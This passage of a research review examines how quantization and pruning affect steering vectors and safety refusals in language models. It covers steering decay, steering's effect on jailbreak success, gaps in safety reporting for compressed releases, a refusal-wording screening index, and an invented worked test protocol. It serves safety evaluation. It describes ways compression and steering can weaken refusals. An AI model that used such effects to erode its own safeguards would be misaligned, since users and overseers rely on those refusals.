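The collapse also broke the method for choosing coefficients with equal effects. Suppose replies normally have 200 tokens, steering can lengthen them to 260, and stronger steering makes every reply fail, which counts as a length of 0. The method takes the median length farthest from 200, which is 0 rather than 260, and sets α* where the median is halfway there, at 100 tokens. The median reaches 100 only as it falls from 260 to 0, so α* lies between the last coefficient that works and the first that breaks the model.

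The rule picked the collapsed value in three of the four models, so the "cost of steering" mostly measured how badly a broken model does mathematics. It averaged 0.529 where at least 30 per cent of replies failed at a neighbouring coefficient, and 0.080 where fewer than 5 per cent did.

Bhandari and Wade fixed the rule by excluding coefficients at which more than 10 per cent of replies fail. In the example, this makes the largest effect 260 tokens and the target 230. Under the new rule, lengthening replies lowered the original models' scores by only 0.006 to 0.023.

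Only Llama showed any sign of losing more accuracy to steering after compression. Its average loss was 0.021 in the original and 0.231 in the 8-bit build, but the 8-bit figure had a standard deviation of 0.327 across at most five runs, so the increase could easily be chance. The repaired figures are also rough for all models. Each length estimate used only about ten prompts, and for Qwen and Gemma the nearest accuracy measurement was two to four steps away from the new α*. Steering could not shorten any model's responses enough to reach even the lowest target, so the accuracy loss from shortening is unknown.

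### Moving a vector from the original to a build

Bhandari and Wade computed a new steering vector in each build, so their results apply to developers who do the same. A developer who compresses a model that already has a steering vector would rather keep it, but that vector was computed from activations that the compressed build does not exactly reproduce. Makarov tested the effect of this mismatch by comparing vectors transferred from the original model with vectors refitted on the NF4 build.

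The experiment used 3,000 prompts that tend to provoke toxic text, and a classifier scored the toxicity of each continuation from 0 to 1. Makarov tested the plain difference vector and several more elaborate methods. The most successful one sorts the activations of words in toxic comments into 32 clusters, computes a steering vector for each cluster, and applies a mixture of these vectors to every token, giving more weight to the nearest clusters. At the highest strength, the plain vector cut average toxicity from 0.167 to 0.025 in the original Gemma and from 0.213 to 0.050 in the original Granite. With the clustered method, average toxicity was 39 per cent lower than with the plain vector in Gemma and 61 per cent lower in Granite.

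Steering transferred from the original model worked about as well as steering refitted to the compressed model. For the plain vector and two clustered methods, none of the 18 comparisons showed a significant difference in toxicity. The 95 per cent intervals rule out transfer increasing toxicity, relative to refitting, by more than 14 per cent of the toxicity that remains when the plain vector is applied to the original model. At the highest steering strength, this means an increase of at most 0.0035 for Gemma and 0.007 for Granite.

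This limit is proportionally looser for the best method, because that method leaves less toxicity. On Granite it leaves about 0.020, so an extra 0.007 would be an increase of more than a third. Makarov also notes that this was not an equivalence test. In one of the six comparisons, the transferred version of this method produced more repetitive text than the refitted one.

A fourth method did better when transferred than when refitted, leaving significantly less toxicity in four of six comparisons. The method is unstable, since restarting its clustering with a different random seed changed its average push by 12 to 29 per cent. Refitting it on a build can therefore introduce a larger change than compression did.

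Makarov's results also suggest almost no steering decay, though the estimate is rough. At the highest strength, the clustered method removed about 91 per cent of the toxicity in both original models, going by the published averages, and 88 to 92 per cent in the quantized ones. But so little toxicity remained at that strength that a quantized model could match the original there and still respond less at moderate strengths.

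These percentages compare each steered build with the same build unsteered. Without steering, NF4 quantization raised toxicity by 12 per cent in Granite and 8 per cent in Gemma, although the increase in Gemma wasn't significant after correction for multiple tests. Comparing the steered NF4 build directly with the steered original would have mixed this increase with any weakening of the steering.

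Both models are base models without chat training, so the experiment doesn't show whether compression preserves behaviour that post-training added. Makarov measured how much steering reduced fluency, but didn't test whether the steered models could still solve problems.

Steering vectors can also carry over between copies of a model pruned by different amounts. Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *To Reason but Not to Stop*, studied reasoning models that get stuck in loops after pruning, often when they have already found the answer. For each model, they took one copy with 50 or 60 per cent of its weights removed and computed the difference between its activations in continuations that finished and in continuations that ran until the token limit. They then used this vector on copies with more or fewer weights, and on the unpruned model.

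For a 14-billion-weight model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, they computed the vector at 60 per cent pruning. Applying it to the copy with 50 per cent pruning raised average accuracy on mathematics and coding from 60.2 to 63.9 per cent, compared with 71.9 per cent for the unpruned model. On individual benchmarks, the gains were often no larger than the variation between runs. In the smallest model, the cosine similarity between vectors computed separately in differently pruned copies was as low as 0.83, lower than any that Bhandari and Wade found in NF4.

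Nguyen and colleagues show that a vector can remain useful across quite different builds if the developer adjusts its strength. They chose a new coefficient for every copy, so their results don't measure steering decay. Steering also improved capability in their tests, so a loss of capability isn't inevitable.

### Steering and refusal

Steering a model towards something harmless, such as a cheerful tone, can also change what it refuses. *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors* (2026) shows that such steering changed how often jailbreaks succeeded in uncompressed models. Removing the part of each vector that lay along the refusal direction reduced the change but didn't eliminate it.

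According to *Safety Cost of Steering Vectors Is Separable and Reducible* (2026), that remedy is unreliable because refusal depends on several directions. The paper proposes finding and removing the part of the vector that weakens refusal, while limiting false refusals and loss of the intended effect.

Bhandari and Wade did not measure refusal while steering, and neither did Makarov. A compressed model could therefore take on the intended tone, with the usual drop in mathematics performance, and still answer harmful requests more often. Bhandari and Wade had planned to steer refusal itself but dropped that plan in July 2026. They were still collecting data on truthfulness and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) when they published.

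Both studies also tested only the 8-bit and NF4 formats of bitsandbytes, not GPTQ or AWQ. Bhandari and Wade describe the bitsandbytes formats as weight-only, but the library's usual 8-bit method, LLM.int8(), rounds most activations as well. If they used it, their 8-bit results include some activation rounding.

No published study seems to have taken a safety-related vector from an original model and added it to the activations of a GPTQ, AWQ or pruned version. Chhabra and Khalili come closest. They added refusal directions to AWQ and pruned models, but computed each direction from the compressed model itself. Their repair method, AIRD, uses the original model's direction but only amplifies what already lies along it. Steering adds a fixed amount however much is already there, so it might still work where pruning has left AIRD little to amplify. Steering decay for refusal is therefore unmeasured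 in AWQ and GPTQ, the two formats in which Kadadekar found the largest losses of refusal.

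## What is tested in practice, and what would an adequate test contain?

Of six compressed releases from 2025 and 2026, only OpenAI's gpt-oss has safety results for the compressed weights in its model card or announcement. Six releases from four publishers are too few to show how common safety testing is.

### What six releases report

gpt-oss is a pair of open-weight models from August 2025. OpenAI post-trained them with most of their weights already in the 4-bit MXFP4 format. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b*, the larger model's card on Hugging Face, all evaluations used the same format, which should include the safety evaluations. NVIDIA's *gpt-oss-120b* reprints eight scores for not complying with requests for disallowed content, and the larger model's range from 0.967 to 1.000. OpenAI didn't publish a 16-bit version, so nobody else can measure what the format changed. But the weights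 OpenAI tested are the ones people download, which matters more to most users.

The Chinese developer Moonshot AI also post-trains its models at low precision. *Kimi K2 Thinking* reports all its benchmark results at 4 bits and describes the speed-up as lossless, but it reports no safety results. Outsiders can't check the lossless claim against a higher-precision original, because the only way to get higher-precision weights is to unpack the 4-bit ones, which stores the same rounded values in more bits.

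The model card for a larger 2026 model, Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3*, lists dozens of capability scores. It gives refusal counts only for competing models on a coding benchmark, where GPT-5.5, for example, refused 3 of 80 tasks. Moonshot AI may have published safety results in the longer technical report that the card links to.

Google's compressed Gemma models use quantization-aware training, which simulates rounding during training so that the weights adapt to it. For Gemma 3, Google trained for about 5,000 steps, using the unquantized model's probabilities as targets. Google's *Gemma 3 QAT Models* reports that this reduced the increase in perplexity caused by 4-bit rounding by 54 per cent. Google measured this with llama.cpp's perplexity program, which can also calculate KL divergence from the original model's saved predictions, but neither measure tests refusal.

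The model card for Google's 27B build, *gemma-3-27b-it-qat-q4_0-gguf*, has a long table of benchmark scores, but they were measured on the pretrained models, which had neither chat training nor 4-bit rounding. The safety section describes tests of Gemma 3 models in general, which used only English prompts, and doesn't mention the 4-bit build.

Google's June 2026 announcement, *Gemma 4 QAT models*, claims higher quality than ordinary quantization but gives no scores and doesn't mention safety. Google also published a version of the weights taken after quantization-aware training (QAT) but before the final rounding. Comparing a quantized model with those weights would isolate the effect of rounding but miss anything the extra training had changed, so a retention test should compare it with the ordinary Gemma 4 chat model.

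The software company Red Hat published the most thorough comparison of the six. It rounded the weights and activations of Gemma 4 31B to NVFP4, a 4-bit floating-point format with one scale for every 16 weights, and calibrated the rounding on 512 chat prompts. Red Hat's *gemma-4-31B-it-NVFP4* compares the build with Google's original on eight benchmarks, repeated with different random seeds, but has no safety results. People download the build about 100,000 times a month. NVIDIA has its own build of the same model in the same format, *Gemma-4-31B-IT-NVFP4*. Kaya found that builds with the same number of bits can shift differently, so a safety test of one build wouldn't be enough to judge the other's safety.

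| Release | Capability of the build | Safety of the build | Uncompressed original |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss, MXFP4 | tested | tested | not published |
| Kimi K2 Thinking, INT4 | tested | no results on the card | not published |
| Kimi K3, MXFP4 | tested | no results on the card | not published |
| Gemma 3 27B, Q4_0 | perplexity | general statement only | public |
| Gemma 4 QAT, Q4_0 | claim without scores | not mentioned | public |
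| Gemma 4 31B, NVFP4 | tested against the original | no results on the card | public |

None of these sources gives safety results for both a compressed build and its original, so a reader can't calculate alignment retention for any of the six. The comparison hardly applies to gpt-oss and the two Kimi models, because only their compressed weights were released and a direct safety test is enough. The comparison becomes useful again when someone compresses such a model further.

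Red Hat reports each result as "recovery", the build's score divided by the original's. This makes losses look small when scores are near 100. On IFEval, for example, the build's strict score without step-by-step thinking was 89.8 per cent, compared with 90.7 for the original. Recovery was 99.0 per cent, but failures rose by a tenth, from 9.3 to 10.2 per cent. Recovery would be more misleading for refusal. If a model refuses 99 per cent of harmful requests and its build recovers 95 per cent of that score, the build answers about six times as many.

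Some of Red Hat's differences are probably noise. With thinking turned on, the build scored 3.6 points higher than the original on LiveCodeBench, a programming test, and rounding is unlikely to have caused that gain. The largest loss, 4.3 points on MATH-500 without thinking, may be partly noise too.

Two other builds have much less evidence. Red Hat's *Kimi-K2-Instruct-quantized.w4a16* lists a preliminary GSM8K score of 94.84 per cent, against 94.92 for the original. AMD's *Kimi K3 Quark MXFP4 AttnFP8* lists 96.36 against 96.82 on the same test. GSM8K has 1,319 questions, so the net differences are one question for Red Hat's build and six for AMD's, but the scores don't show how many individual answers changed.

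### Can the wording of refusals replace a safety test?

A publisher with dozens of builds might want a quick way to decide which ones need a safety test. Kadadekar proposes the Refusal Template Stability Index (RTSI), which measures how much the wording of a model's refusals has changed. It uses four features:

- the share of refusals that begin with the most common opening
- the number of different openings divided by the number of refusals
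- how evenly the refusals are spread across those openings, measured by entropy
- the average length of a refusal in tokens

The score is

RTSI = w₁φ₁ + w₂φ₂ + w₃φ₃ + w₄φ₄

Each φ is the size of the change in one feature between the baseline and the build, rescaled so that the smallest change among the study's builds is 0 and the largest is 1. Each weight w is proportional to the absolute correlation between that feature and lost refusals in the same builds. The absolute correlations were 0.78 for the number of different openings, 0.66 for refusal length and 0.56 for the most common opening.

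Kadadekar treats a score below 0.10 as low risk and a score of 0.40 or more as high risk. The GPTQ build of Llama-3.2-1B scored 0.43. The share of its refusals that began with the most common opening fell by 33.5 points, and its average refusal grew by 68 tokens.

Of the 45 compressed builds, the index cleared 23 and flagged 22. The flagged builds included all ten whose quality held roughly steady while their refusal rate fell by at least 10 points. Some of the other 12 had lost both quality and refusals, so not all of them were false alarms.

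Kadadekar chose the features, weights and cutoffs using the same 45 builds, which gave the index an advantage it wouldn't have on new builds. Kadadekar then left out one build at a time, recalculated the weights and ranges from the other 44, and scored the omitted build. The index still caught all ten and cleared 23. But the features and cutoffs stayed the same, and other builds of the same model remained in the calculation. Leaving out all builds of one model at a time would be a harder test. Even without these problems, ten catches out of ten are compatible with a true catch rate of 72 per cent.

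A developer could also get a perfect score on these builds without reading any replies, by flagging every AWQ and GPTQ build and every GGUF build at 3 bits or fewer. This rule flags 23 builds, clears 22 and catches the same ten. It too was chosen after the results were known, and it would raise many false alarms in Prasad and Pal's study, where most AWQ builds kept their safety.

The index's success is partly circular. Kadadekar counted lost refusals by keyword, so a build that only rewords its refusals can appear to lose them and also get a high RTSI score. For example, the 3-bit build of Llama-3.2-1B is one of the ten, but when the judge model labeled the responses, no 3-bit GGUF build's refusal rate changed by more than 8.2 points.

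Kadadekar also compared RTSI with simpler screens. Counting different openings caught nine of the ten, and the change in refusal rate reportedly caught eight while flagging 23 builds. The second result is odd because the ten are defined partly by a fall in refusal rate. At most 17 of the 45 builds had a fall of 10 points or more when refusals were counted by keyword, so the 23 largest falls should include all ten. Kadadekar may have measured the refusal rate differently here.

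The rescaling makes scores hard to compare across studies. If a feature changes by 0.2 and the largest change in the study is 0.4, its rescaled score is about 0.5. Adding one badly damaged build with a change of 0.8 would lower that score to about 0.25, so a build that was flagged before could now pass. Kadadekar says that testers should recalibrate the index for other judges, larger models, conversations of several turns and other languages.

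The index measures refusals, so it cannot assess a build that never refuses. Kadadekar tried it on published jailbreak replies from two uncompressed models, one of which had refused none of 100 requests. That model scored 0, the lowest possible risk. Kadadekar treats such cases as missing data, but a tester who read only the score would approve a build that never refuses.

The index also saves little time. A tester still has to send the harmful requests and identify the refusals, so using the index mainly avoids the judging step. Across all 51 rows of the study, the safety runs took about 35 GPU hours to generate the replies and about 15 to judge them. In total, this is roughly an hour per row for models of up to 7 billion parameters.

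Nobody seems to have checked RTSI on another study's compressed models. That would require the full text of refusals from several compressed copies of one model, and Kadadekar found no public set. Kaya released every label but withheld the replies because they include harmful text. Researchers can request them. For now, RTSI could help decide which compressed copies to test first. Kadadekar doesn't treat a low score as proof of safety and recommends testing quality and safety in parallel.

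### An adequate test, step by step

The rest of this section uses an invented example. A developer wants to put a customer-service assistant on laptops with 16 GB of memory. The original chat model has 8 billion weights and takes up 16 GB at 16 bits per weight. A steering vector makes its replies friendlier. The developer hopes to ship a 4-bit build of about 5 GB.

**The original and the build should get the same prompts and chat template.** The developer runs both in the same program and checks the exact text each one receives, including the markers around each turn. If customers will get a compressed KV cache, the build should use it during the test while the original keeps a 16-bit cache, so that the comparison includes the cache's effect. If refusals drop, Xu and colleagues' diagnostic can help find the layer responsible. The developer also records a hash of the weight files, a short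 code that changes if the files do, as Kaya did for the originals.

An 8-bit build should go through every test as a control. If its flips in one direction don't nearly cancel those in the other, the developer should check the set-up for faults before attributing a shift in the 4-bit build to rounding. The control should round only the weights, because Abbas and colleagues found a real shift in one model when 8-bit rounding also covered activations.

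**The models write their answers.** The developer uses 2,000 questions with checkable answers, some from standard benchmarks and some like those customers will ask. The questions include long inputs and cover every language the assistant will support. The developer compares the answers question by question and counts gains and losses separately.

An adequate test has 1,000 harmful and 1,000 harmless requests, written in similar styles. The developer reports results for jailbreaks and forced starts separately, because each of Kaya's two significant shifts appeared in only one of those settings. If the assistant will write about groups of people, the developer adds an open-ended bias test, because Ferrara found losses in open-ended writing that direct harmful requests didn't reveal.

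In an adequate test, a judge model labels every reply as refusing, complying or broken, and a person checks its labels. Without knowing which model wrote each reply, the person relabels every pair whose two labels differ, plus 200 random pairs whose labels match. Relabeling the pairs that differ takes little time because there are few of them, and it matters because they determine the result.

Before generating any replies, the developer writes down margins for how much change is acceptable. Accuracy may fall by up to 3 points, and refusals of harmless requests may move by up to 2 points either way. Compliance with harmful requests may rise by only 1 point, because the original model complies with just 3 per cent of them. A build passes if its 90 per cent intervals lie within these margins. Kadadekar also sets limits in percentage points, but uses them as practical tolerances without a formal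 equivalence test.

The table shows the invented results, with changes from the original in percentage points.

| | Original | 8-bit control | 4-bit build | Allowed change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 82.0% | −0.1 (−0.8 to +0.6) | −1.0 (−2.2 to +0.2) | −3 or better |
| Compliance with harmful requests | 3.0% | +0.2 (−0.5 to +0.9) | +3.0 (+1.9 to +4.1) | +1 at most |
| Refusal of harmless requests | 6.0% | +0.1 (−0.6 to +0.8) | −0.8 (−1.8 to +0.2) | −2 to +2 |

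The 4-bit build passes the capability test. It gets 110 questions wrong that the original got right, and 90 right that the original got wrong, so the two models match on whether an answer is right about 90 per cent of the time. It also passes the test on harmless requests. But it complies with 60 harmful requests where the original complied with 30, because it complies with 38 that the original refused and refuses only 8 that the original complied with.

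The person relabelling the flips confirms 33 of the 38 and 7 of the 8, and finds no missed flips in the random sample. That lowers the shift to +2.6 points, with an interval of +1.6 to +3.6. The whole interval is still above the 1-point margin, so the 4-bit build fails. The 8-bit control passes all three tests and, at about 8.5 GB, fits on the laptops.

A steering coefficient of 8 makes 70 per cent of replies friendly in the original model but 67 per cent in the 8-bit build, so the developer recalibrates the build's coefficient to 8.5, which gives 70 per cent. Steering can also change what a model refuses, so the developer repeats the accuracy and refusal tests with steering on in both models. The steered build complies with harmful requests 0.2 percentage points more often than the steered original, with an interval of −0.5 to +0.9. This result and the other two stay within their margins.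 Comparing two steered models can't show harm that steering does to both, so the developer separately checks that the steered build's total rate of compliance with harmful requests, 3.4 per cent, is acceptable.

The developer releases the 8-bit build with a coefficient of 8.5 and rejects the 4-bit one. The release includes the label for every prompt, so others can count the flips without seeing harmful replies. If the developer later makes another 4-bit build, they test it on new prompts, since trying build after build on the same prompts would eventually produce a pass by luck.
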